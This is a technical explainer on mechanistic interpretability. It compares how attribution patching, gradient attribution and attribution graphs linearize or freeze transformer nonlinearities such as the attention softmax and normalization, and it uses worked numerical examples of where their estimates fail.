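# Linear approximations in attribution patching, gradient attribution and attribution graphs: where they fail together and by how much

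## Estimating the effect of a part of a network from its gradient

In research on language models, attribution means finding which internal parts of a model produced a given output. For example, a model given the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" will usually continue with "Spain", and some of its components carry the information that leads from the prompt to that answer. An attribution method scores each component by its share in the result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these scores as evidence for circuits, which are small groups of components that carry out a task together.

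The direct way to score a component is to change it, run the model again and measure how the output changes. Large models have too many components to do this for each one, so most large-scale work approximates the network near one input with a linear function, whose effects are easy to compute. Gradient methods such as attribution patching get that function by taking derivatives. Attribution graphs, a more recent tool, get it partly by treating certain operations as constants.

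### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. It starts as an embedding, which is a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it without overwriting what is there, so the output of an early component stays available to all later layers and to the final prediction.

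Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads. Each head computes three kinds of vector from the residual stream: a query at the position that receives information, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

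Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. They multiply the stream vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Each of the intermediate numbers is a neuron. A normalization step rescales the input to each attention or MLP layer to a standard size. After the last layer, a final normalization and one more matrix produce the logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts them into probabilities.

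Most of these steps are additions and matrix multiplications, which are linear. *Attribution Patching*, the write-up by Neel Nanda that gave the method its name, lists five nonlinear steps: the softmax in attention, the nonlinear function in the neurons, the multiplication of values by attention weights, normalization, and the final softmax. Any linear approximation of a transformer has to handle each of them.

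### Activation patching and what it costs

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes on a particular input. Activation patching replaces one of them with its value from another input, reruns the model and measures the change in the output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, illustrate this with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country. The corrupted prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing, which changes the right answer from Spain to China. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the Barcelona prompt again with one activation, such as the output of one neuron at one token position, set to its Beijing value. The model recomputes all later layers from there. If the log-probability of "Spain" drops substantially, that neuron carried information about the city that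 the answer depended on.

Some notation makes this exact. The run that receives the replacement is the base run, here the one on Barcelona. Let a be the activation in the base run and a′ its value on the other prompt, and write δ = a′ − a for the patch difference. Let M be the metric, a single number that summarizes the output, as a function of this one activation while the prompt and everything upstream stay the same. The effect of the patch is

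Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

The choice of prompts determines what such an experiment can find. Both prompts are in English, have the same two-line layout, and call for the name of a country. Components that handle these shared features have similar activations in the two runs, so patching them changes little, however much the model depends on them. δ is exactly zero at positions before the city's name, because attention in these models only reaches backwards. A large effect therefore shows where the model processes the difference between the prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and gives no information about behaviour on other prompts.

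The choice of metric also matters. Nanda recommends the difference between two logits where the task has two candidate answers. He warns against plain probability because it is exponential in the logits, so a patch that recovers half of a log-probability difference can appear to have almost no effect. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log-probability of the correct token, and note that a logit difference, which is linear in the final logits, might make a linear method look better than it is.

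Each patch needs its own forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) because each one sends a different change through the later layers. This is manageable for a few dozen layers but impractical for neurons. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each token position as a separate part, which gives 2.7 billion parts for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand forward passes a second, patching them all would take about a month for one pair of prompts. Averaging over a hundred pairs would take a hundred times as long.

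### Attribution patching

The shortcut begins with a Taylor expansion, which writes the value of a smooth function at one point in terms of its derivatives at another:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the metric changes as each element of the activation changes, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those rates themselves change. Attribution patching keeps the first-order term and drops the rest. Its estimate of Δ is

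∇M(a)·δ,

the gradient at the base run times the patch difference, summed over the elements of the activation. Suppose the activation is a single number, 2 in the base run and 5 on the other prompt, and that at 2 the metric rises by 0.4 for each unit of increase. The estimated effect is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Whether the metric would go on rising at that rate all the way to 5 is a question the calculation leaves alone.

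The saving in computation comes from backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train neural networks. It starts from the metric and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate each layer's derivatives from those of the layer after it. One backward pass therefore gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation in the network, including that activation's influence through all later layers. One forward pass on each of the two prompts supplies a and a′. Two forward passes and one backward pass are thus enough to score every part, with only subtraction, multiplication and addition left to do.

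Nanda calculates the speedup from attribution patching for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four, which makes it 30,000 times faster. Nanda admits that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch position by position only the heads that mattered.

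Linearity also means that scores within a layer can be added. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and the score of an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because part of the effect of a head in layer 7 on the output passes through the heads in layer 8, and the sum would count that part twice.

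### Gradient times activation

An older, simpler method multiplies the gradient by the activation itself and needs no second prompt. It is the same estimate with the replacement value a′ set to zero, so δ = −a and the formula gives −∇M(a)·a. This is a linear approximation to zero ablation, which deletes a component by setting its output to zero. Most users drop the minus sign so that a positive score marks a component that supports the output. Nanda multiplied each attention weight by its gradient and found that, on a single prompt, this picked out many of the heads that matter and filtered out connections that had large weights but little influence on the answer.

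Gradient times activation lacks the control that a second prompt provides. Take the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should continue with "Mary". Patching from a version where the second "John" is replaced with "Mary" isolates how the model tracks who gave the bag. Gradient times activation also scores the parts of the network that make it predict a name at all. It also compares each activation with zero, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation and that ablations tend to push a model further from its normal working range than patches from a real prompt do. The linear estimate can also be less accurate, because it must cover a change equal to the entire activation, which is often larger than the difference in activations between two similar prompts.

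### Where the method came from

Nanda developed attribution patching at the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2022, with a team that included Chris Olah, and published it in 2023 as an incomplete project. Kramár and colleagues trace the same first-order estimate to papers from 2016 and 2017 on pruning, the removal of parts that a network can do without. Nanda's contribution was to apply the estimate to the carefully chosen pairs of prompts that interpretability researchers were already using.

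He proposed it as a way of generating hypotheses. A user would rank all the parts by score and check the top of the list with real activation patching. For this use, false negatives are much worse than false positives, because the user never checks a part that has a large effect but a score near zero, whereas checking a part with an inflated score wastes one forward pass but exposes the error.

Nanda also set down where he expected the method to work, under the label of wild speculation with limited empirical backing. He was hopeful about:

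- small, targeted patches, such as the output of one head or one neuron;
- parts close to the end of a circuit, with few curved functions between them and the metric;
- circuits that mostly route information from one position to another through attention;
- moderate changes in an important activation, for instance an attention weight that goes from 0.3 to 0.7.

Nanda expected the estimates to be poor for large activations such as the whole residual stream, for circuits that rely on MLP layers, and for early parts of deep circuits, especially the embedding. He also expected them to be poor where a crucial attention weight starts very near zero or one, and where several things must change together to have any effect. He tested the method on only one task, completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, in GPT-2 Small. The estimates matched the effects of real patches well for head outputs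 and most layer outputs, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. One task in one small model is weak evidence that the method works generally, and he asked others to look for cases where it fails.

### The straight-line assumption

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how the metric changes as the activation moves gradually from its base value a to its replacement a + δ, with the rest of the network responding at each step. If the metric is plotted along this path, the true effect is the difference in height between the two ends of the curve. Attribution patching measures the slope at a and extends a straight line to a + δ. Its estimate equals the true effect when the slope is constant along the path, or when the bends in the curve happen to cancel.

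For this estimate to be accurate, the network only has to be close to linear between the part's Barcelona value and its Beijing value. It might be, because a single head or neuron contributes a small fraction of the residual stream, so replacing its output should have little effect on the network. But δ is the full difference between the two values, so its length depends on the prompts and may not be small. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as the quadratic term of the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, plus a smaller remainder. Doubling δ doubles the estimate and quadruples the quadratic term. Zhang and Wang also find that the curvature arises mainly in the network downstream of the patch, so the estimate for a part can be inaccurate even when the part itself is close to linear.

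The linear estimate can be too large or too small. For one connection in a circuit, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plots the metric along the path and shows a curve that starts steep and then levels off, so the estimate is too large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that where the gradient is close to zero in the base run, the score will be small regardless of how much the activation matters. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also attributes large errors to curvature over a finite patch. Integrated gradients, one family of remedies, averages the slope over several points along the path.

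The gradient estimate of a neuron's effect can depend on whether it uses the neuron's value before or after the nonlinear activation function. Patching either value has the same real effect, because the first determines the second, but the gradient estimates differ. Kramár and colleagues use the value after the function, so the estimate has one fewer nonlinearity to approximate.

### The base run changes the answer

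Activation patching can insert a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour (noising), or a clean activation into the corrupted run to see what restores it (denoising). Attribution patching can approximate either by taking the gradient at the run being patched. Nanda's write-up takes it at the corrupted run, as do Zhang and Wang. Kramár and colleagues take it at the clean run, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* Scores computed with gradients from different runs are not interchangeable.

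The slope of a curve can differ between its two ends, so the estimate can depend on which prompt the gradient is taken from. Suppose the metric is the square of a single activation, which is 1 on one prompt and 3 on the other. Changing the activation from 1 to 3 raises the metric by 8, and the reverse change lowers it by 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so multiplying by the activation change of 2 gives an estimated rise of 4. The slope at 3 is 6, which gives an estimated fall of 12 for the reverse change.

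The other reason would remain even if every estimate were perfect: noising and denoising are different experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a circuit in which two components, A and B, feed an AND gate or an OR gate. Let each component be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and write AND as A × B and OR as A + B − A × B. Patching A alone then gives these results:

| Gate | Base run | True effect of patching A | Gradient times δ |
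|---|---|---|---|
| AND | clean | −1 | −1 |
| AND | corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| OR | clean | 0 | 0 |
| OR | corrupted | +1 | +1 |

The linear estimate is exact in all four rows because both formulas are linear in A when B is held fixed. Yet A looks essential in two rows and irrelevant in the other two. Restoring A has no effect in an AND gate while B is still corrupted, and removing A has no effect in an OR gate while B is still intact. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, real transformers have counterparts to both gates, with a later head that depends on an earlier one behaving like AND and a backup head that can stand in for another behaving like OR. A score of zero may therefore be correct for the patch being estimated, even though that patch doesn't measure what the user wanted to know.

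Accuracy can also depend on the base run. On the task with the names, Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution patching did notably worse when they judged it against denoising instead of noising, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

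## How attribution graphs are built and what they hold fixed

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes are parts of the computation, and its edges give the effect of each part on later ones, so a user can trace the steps from the prompt to the predicted token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's current version of the method and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

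Attribution patching takes derivatives through the unmodified network. Ameisen and colleagues instead modify the network so that every step from one node to the next is linear. They replace the MLP layers with a substitute that is easier to interpret, and hold the attention patterns and normalization scales at their values on the prompt.

### Transcoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so single neurons make poor nodes. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using many more units, called features, than the layer has neurons. Training penalizes feature activity, so only a few features are active on any token, and many of these respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital".

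With h as the input to the MLP layer and y as its output, a transcoder for a single layer computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ŷ is its reconstruction of y and the b terms are constants. Each feature has an encoder vector, one row of W_enc, and the dot product of this vector with h (plus the constant) is the feature's pre-activation. The function f turns pre-activations into activations by setting the weak ones to zero. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Each feature also has a decoder vector, one column of W_dec, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

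A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations at the same place it reads them, so the MLP's nonlinear function still lies between the features of one layer and those of the next. A transcoder instead reads the input to the MLP and approximates the MLP's output as a sum of contributions from the transcoder's active features.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so its reconstruction at layer 5 is the sum of what the features of layers 1 to 5 write there. Their largest version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. They estimate that training a transcoder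 with 5 million features on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 3,800 hours on an H100.

The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version had only features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model really does build up the signal layer by layer, the shorter graph hides this. A review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, with researchers from five organizations, found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better on GPT-2 even with the same number of parameters, but that single-layer ones were not dramatically worse. Many later studies use single-layer transcoders, which need less computation and memory.

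### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP layer with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model. It can be run like any language model, but it only roughly reproduces the original's outputs. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Reconstruction errors in early layers change the input to later layers and compound.

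For a single prompt, they correct the copy in two ways. They run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalization denominators (the numbers that normalization divides the stream by) at their values from that run. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt.

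Researchers divide an attention head into a QK circuit (queries and keys), which determines where it reads, and an OV circuit (outputs and values), which determines what it copies. The local replacement model holds constant the attention weights that the QK circuit computes. It keeps the full OV circuit, so information still moves between positions.

### The weight of an edge

The graph has four types of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms, and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature active at two positions counts as two nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because they are constants that the method cannot explain.

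For a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer, the weight of the edge is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t.

The symbols have these meanings:

- a_s is the activation of the source feature on this prompt.
- w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the amount by which t's pre-activation rises for each unit of a_s.
- ℓ runs over the layers to which s writes, from its own layer up to the one before t's.
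- d_ℓ is the decoder vector with which s writes to layer ℓ.
- e_t is the encoder vector of t.
- J_ℓ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, which connects the residual stream at s's position and layer ℓ to the stream at t's position and layer. The calculation treats attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs as constants.

The Jacobian is a sum over every route from the source s to the target t. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and by one attention weight. If s and t are at different positions, every route includes at least one head. Suppose that s has an activation of 3 and that one head attends from t's position to s's position with a weight of 0.5. Suppose also that s's decoder vector, once multiplied by that head's OV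 matrix, has a dot product of 0.8 with t's encoder vector. If there is no other route, the edge is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how the software uses backpropagation to avoid computing each route separately. The program places the target's encoder vector at the target's input as if it were a gradient and backpropagates from there. Stop-gradient instructions make the program treat the fixed quantities as constants, so no gradient flows back through them. For each earlier node, the program takes the dot product of the gradient that reaches the node and the vector the node writes, then multiplies by the node's activation if the node is a feature. When the target is a logit, the starting vector is the one that converts the final residual stream into that token's score, minus the average of those vectors over the vocabulary.

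One backward pass yields all the edges into one target, so a complete graph needs a pass for every active feature and every chosen logit. Attribution patching needs one backward pass in total. The extra passes give the edges between features as well as each feature's effect on the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the work to the 7,500 most influential features and reports that it takes from a few seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter model.

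The edge formula is a version of gradient times activation. The target t is a feature's pre-activation or a logit, and the derivative does not pass through the operations held constant. Because MLP outputs are also held constant, an edge measures only the direct effect of the source s on t. Effects that pass through other features appear as paths of several edges.

### Why the edges add up exactly

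A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the normalized residual stream, and the stream is a sum of everything that earlier layers wrote to it. With the attention weights and denominators fixed, each of those contributions reaches the target through multiplication by constants. The pre-activation h_t is then exactly the sum of the incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t).

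Any constant terms in the transcoder or the attention layers add a fixed amount to the sum. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, combines these constants into one number per target and leaves them out of the graph. The sum gives the target's pre-activation, before the threshold is applied. In the example above, if the other incoming edges add 0.6, h_t is 1.8. With a threshold of 1, removing s would lower the pre-activation to 0.6 and switch the feature off. Its activation would therefore fall by 1.8, although the edge from s is only 1.2.

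This exactness is the main attraction of the design. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built an earlier version in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, and stress that their graph is linear without approximating any function linearly. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast exact edge weights with the faster but lower-quality estimates of gradient methods. Both descriptions are accurate for the altered network, but the fact that the edges add up does not show whether the original network would respond to a change in the same way.

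The match between the two networks' outputs is no better as evidence, because the error terms guarantee it. If a transcoder had learned nothing and output zero on every input, each error term would equal the whole MLP output, and the local replacement model would still reproduce every logit exactly. A user would notice this failure, since the only nodes besides embeddings and logits would be errors, but a less extreme one is harder to see. For example, if an MLP outputs 5 on the prompt and the transcoder outputs 4, the error term is 1. If an upstream change then raises the MLP's output to 8 and the transcoder's to 5, the local replacement model keeps the error term at 1 and gives 6 instead of 8.

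Ameisen and colleagues accept that the two models may use different mechanisms, and they test their graphs by perturbing features in the original model. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away. This comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope at the chosen point, while the local replacement model is only guaranteed to have the right value there. Its slope can be wrong because it holds attention patterns and normalization scales fixed, and because the transcoder's slope need not equal the MLP's. As the change gets smaller, the Taylor approximation's error becomes negligible relative to the true effect (provided the slope is not zero), but the local replacement model can still miss a fixed share of that effect.

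### Pruning

A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. They first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to one. This gives a matrix N whose entries are shares of a node's input. The total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is

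B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. If a feature supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 40% of a logit's input, and the first also supplies 10% of the logit's input directly, its influence on the logit is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The program ranks nodes by their influence on the logits, weighting each logit by its token's probability, and keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. It then does the same for the remaining edges with a threshold of 98%. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one prompt asking for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", the default node threshold left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236.

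Pruning makes the graph less precise because a feature's remaining incoming edges no longer sum to its pre-activation. Influence also ignores sign. If a feature has two inputs of +5 and −4, they nearly cancel, leaving a pre-activation of 1, but they count as 56% and 44% of the influence on it. A node's influence is useful for deciding what to look at first, but it doesn't estimate how far removing the node would move the logit.

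### Linearizing and freezing

The table below shows how the standard form of each method treats the main nonlinear operations. Gradient attribution here means gradient times activation in the unmodified network.

| Operation | Gradient attribution | Attribution patching | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention softmax | Linearized | Linearized | Frozen |
| Normalization | Linearized | Linearized | Frozen (the denominator) |
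| MLP nonlinearity | Linearized | Linearized | Replaced by a transcoder plus a constant error |
| Feature threshold | Not in the original model | Not in the original model | Frozen; inactive features left out |

The first two columns are identical because both methods use the same gradient and differ only in what they multiply it by. Kramár and colleagues describe attribution patching as a linear approximation to the entire rest of the model, including the attention softmax. The gradient therefore includes a first-order estimate of how a patch would change where a head attends. An attribution graph omits this change because it freezes attention.

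A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attention head reads from two positions, with a value of 4 at the first and 0 at the second. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the first position's score minus the second's. In the base run s is 0, so the weight is 0.5 and the head's output is 2. A patch at the first position raises the value there to 6 and s to 1. The weight becomes 0.73 and the output 4.39, so the true effect is 2.39.

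The slope of the weight at s = 0 is 0.25. Linearizing counts both changes, the value at the old weight and the weight at the old value: 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 2. Freezing the weight keeps only the first term, which is 1. Scaling the patch down gives these results:

| Size of the patch | True effect | Linearized | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.39 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
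| One tenth | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

As the patch shrinks, the linearized estimate approaches the true effect, while the frozen estimate still misses about half of it because it has the wrong slope, as described above. If the patch had changed only the value and not s, both estimates would have been exact. If the weight had started very close to zero or one, the slope of the softmax would have been almost zero, and the linearized estimate would have nearly equaled the frozen one.

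With normalization, freezing can err in the other direction and make a part look more important than it is. For example, a simplified normalization might divide a stream of two numbers, 3 and 4, by the vector's length, 5. Raising the 3 to 4 also lengthens the vector, so the first normalized number rises by only 0.107. Linearizing gives a rise of 0.128, while freezing the denominator gives 0.2 because it ignores the extra length.

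Ameisen and colleagues give an example of what frozen attention can leave out. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph contains separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to that output, but "National" has almost no influence in it. They suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where heads attend. Their graphs are least useful where the output depends mainly on attention, as in copying a repeated phrase or answering a multiple-choice question.

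How much of an effect runs through attention weights depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) froze the original network's attention weights during real patches of a whole activation, and 0.90 of the effect remained. It also cites work that steered a model's refusals by adding a vector to its activations, where freezing all attention scores reduced performance by less than 9%. But for swaps along a direction that training had selected, much of what the paper calls the off-route effect ran through the attention weights. The 0.90 figure is encouraging for frozen attention, but it comes from one setting and a network with its MLP layers intact, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of an attribution graph.

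An attribution graph and a set of attribution patching scores can also disagree for reasons unrelated to freezing. Attribution patching estimates the total effect on the output of replacing a component's value with its value on a second prompt. An edge in the graph gives a feature's direct effect on one other node, relative to setting the feature to zero. A user has to make both methods measure the same change and the same kind of effect before concluding that frozen attention caused a disagreement.

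Users can't always tell from a method's name which operations it freezes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes GIM, a gradient method that treats the normalization factor as a constant, as attribution graphs do, but still sends gradients through the attention softmax. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), GIM computes the softmax's gradient at a higher temperature, which flattens the attention weights and so keeps the gradient away from zero. Relevance patching, another correction, also changes the rules of the backward pass.

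### Frozen Jacobians in current use

Most researchers outside Anthropic who build attribution graphs get these choices from the software they use. Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that implements the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The library freezes attention patterns and normalization factors, and Hanna and colleagues warn in their paper that the graphs often miss features relevant to attention. Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs that users had generated on Neuronpedia, a website where people can use the tool without programming.

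Papers from 2026 still use this construction, some for purposes other than predicting text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses it to look for signs that Alibaba's Qwen-3 models choose a later word before writing the current one. It calls the direct effects exact and notes that they leave out a feature's influence on attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that also takes images, and lists the "frozen transformer Jacobian" as one factor in its edge weights. DifFRACT freezes attention and normalization in the same way, and computes a separate graph for a chosen feature at one step of image generation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard graph but traces back from the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations,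 instead of from a logit as in earlier work.

Some newer tools try to explain attention. Ge and colleagues had already traced individual attention scores to pairs of features after building their graph, with one feature at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. Neuronpedia (2026) has since launched a version of circuit tracing from the research group OpenMOSS that adds QK circuit tracing and Lorsa, a sparse substitute for attention layers.

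## Attention: saturated weights and frozen patterns

The head in the softmax example above began with its attention split evenly between two positions, where the softmax is steepest. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position, the linearized and frozen estimates can fail together.

### A weight that starts near one

Suppose a head can attend to two keys, A and B, with values of 1 and 0, and let the metric be the head's output. The metric then equals the attention weight on A, which is the sigmoid of a single number:

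σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

where s is A's score minus B's. In the base run s is 6 and the weight is 0.998. A patch to the query lowers s to −2 and the weight to 0.119, so the true effect is −0.878.

The slope of the sigmoid is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), which is only 0.0025 at s = 6. Multiplying it by the change in s, −8, gives an estimate of −0.020, about 2% of the true effect. With the attention pattern frozen, the estimate is 0, because the patch changes only the pattern. The two methods share a false negative, so a user who ran both would wrongly conclude that the query hardly matters.

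The error is no longer shared if the base run is the one with s = −2:

| Change in s | True effect | Gradient estimate | Frozen pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | 0 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 | 0 |
| −2 to 2 | +0.762 | +0.420 | 0 |
| −2 to 12 | +0.881 | +1.470 | 0 |
| −6 to 6 | +0.995 | +0.030 | 0 |

The gradient estimate for the patch from −2 to 6 is accurate partly by luck. The slope is 0.105 at −2, rises to 0.25 at s = 0 and then falls back towards zero. A straight line with the initial slope is therefore too shallow at first and too steep later, and at s = 6 the two errors nearly cancel. If the patch stops at 2, the estimate is little more than half the true effect. If it continues to 12, the estimate is 1.47, although an attention weight can never change by more than 1. Switching the base run does not always fix the estimate, because the gradient fails from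 either end when both prompts put the head in a flat region, as in the last row.

The example covers more than heads with two keys. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid whenever a patch changes only one key. With a_j as the score of key j, its weight is

σ(a_j − log Σ_{k≠j} e^{a_k}),

and the sum over the other keys stays constant. A patched query is more complicated because it changes every score at once, but the flat regions are still there.

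With attention patterns frozen, the estimated effect of changing an attention score is 0, whatever the attention weight's initial value and however much it changes, because the local replacement model has no path from attention scores to the output.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives in the open model Pythia-12B, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. They patched every query, key, value and head output at every position, ranked these components by true effect, and compared this ranking with attribution patching's. Attribution patching ranked many components with large effects far too low, especially keys and queries. Patching many of these components changed an attention weight considerably, as we would expect if saturation caused the errors.

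Their correction, part of an improved method called AtP\*, recomputes the attention softmax exactly and keeps the linear approximation for everything after it. For a query, the estimate is

(p_patch − p)ᵀ ∂M/∂p.

Here p is the vector of attention weights in the base run, and p_patch is the vector of weights computed by applying the softmax to the replacement query and the base run's keys. The last factor is the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights, taken at the base run. In the sigmoid example, the metric is linear in the weight, so this estimate is exact.

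Correcting all the queries takes about as much compute as attention does in one forward pass. Keys take more work, because each key affects the attention weights of queries at its own position and every later one, and the estimate has to sum over all of them. Doing this naively for every key takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the sigmoid property, which means that when one key's score changes, the other keys' weights keep their proportions and can be rescaled without running the softmax again. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a patch raises the 0.5 to 0.8. The remaining weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, so the other two become 0.12 and 0.08. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

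On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, the QK fix removed many of the false negatives among attention components. It accounted for most of the improvement there, and GradDrop, a separate correction for effects that cancel, accounted for a smaller part. Kramár and colleagues tested the rankings but did not test how closely the estimates matched the sizes of the true effects.

The correction is also limited to queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax. If a neuron in layer 3 matters because it changes a query in layer 8, its score still depends on the slope of layer 8's softmax in the base run, so saturation there can hide the neuron's effect. Kramár and colleagues recommend the correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many prompts.

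### When other keys take up the weight

The gradient at an attention score can also vanish when no single weight is close to one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, the paper by Edin and colleagues that introduced GIM, derives the general formula. Let p_j be the attention weight on key j, and let g_j be the derivative of the metric with respect to that weight. Then

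∂M/∂a_j = p_j Σ_{k≠j} p_k (g_j − g_k).

Raising the score of key j takes weight from every other key in proportion to that key's weight, so the result depends on how much more useful j's value is than theirs. The gradient is small if p_j is near zero, or if the other weights are all near zero, which is the saturated case above. It is also small if the keys that share the weight have similar values, because moving weight between them then changes little.

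Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and illustrate it with three keys. Two have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, and the third has a weight and value of 0. Removing the large score of either of the first two keys moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third key, and the output falls to 0.

Whether a score of zero is an error here depends on what is patched. If a user patches one of the two keys, the true effect is zero and the gradient is right. This is the OR gate from the discussion of noising and denoising. But one component can move both scores, for instance by changing the query. Suppose the three scores are 4, 4 and 0, which gives weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and that patching one component lowers both large scores to −4. The output falls from 0.991 to 0.035, a true effect of −0.956. The gradient estimate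 is −0.072 and the frozen estimate is 0. Activation patching would therefore find a component that both linear methods score near zero.

The higher softmax temperature in GIM's backward pass is meant to make such components visible. Edin and colleagues divide the scores by 2, which flattens the weights in the three-key example to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The third key, whose value differs from the others, now counts about seven times as much in the formula, so the gradient no longer vanishes. Edin and colleagues found this change by experiment and chose the temperature from results on one model and two datasets. The change tends to move the estimate in the right direction, with no guarantee about the size.

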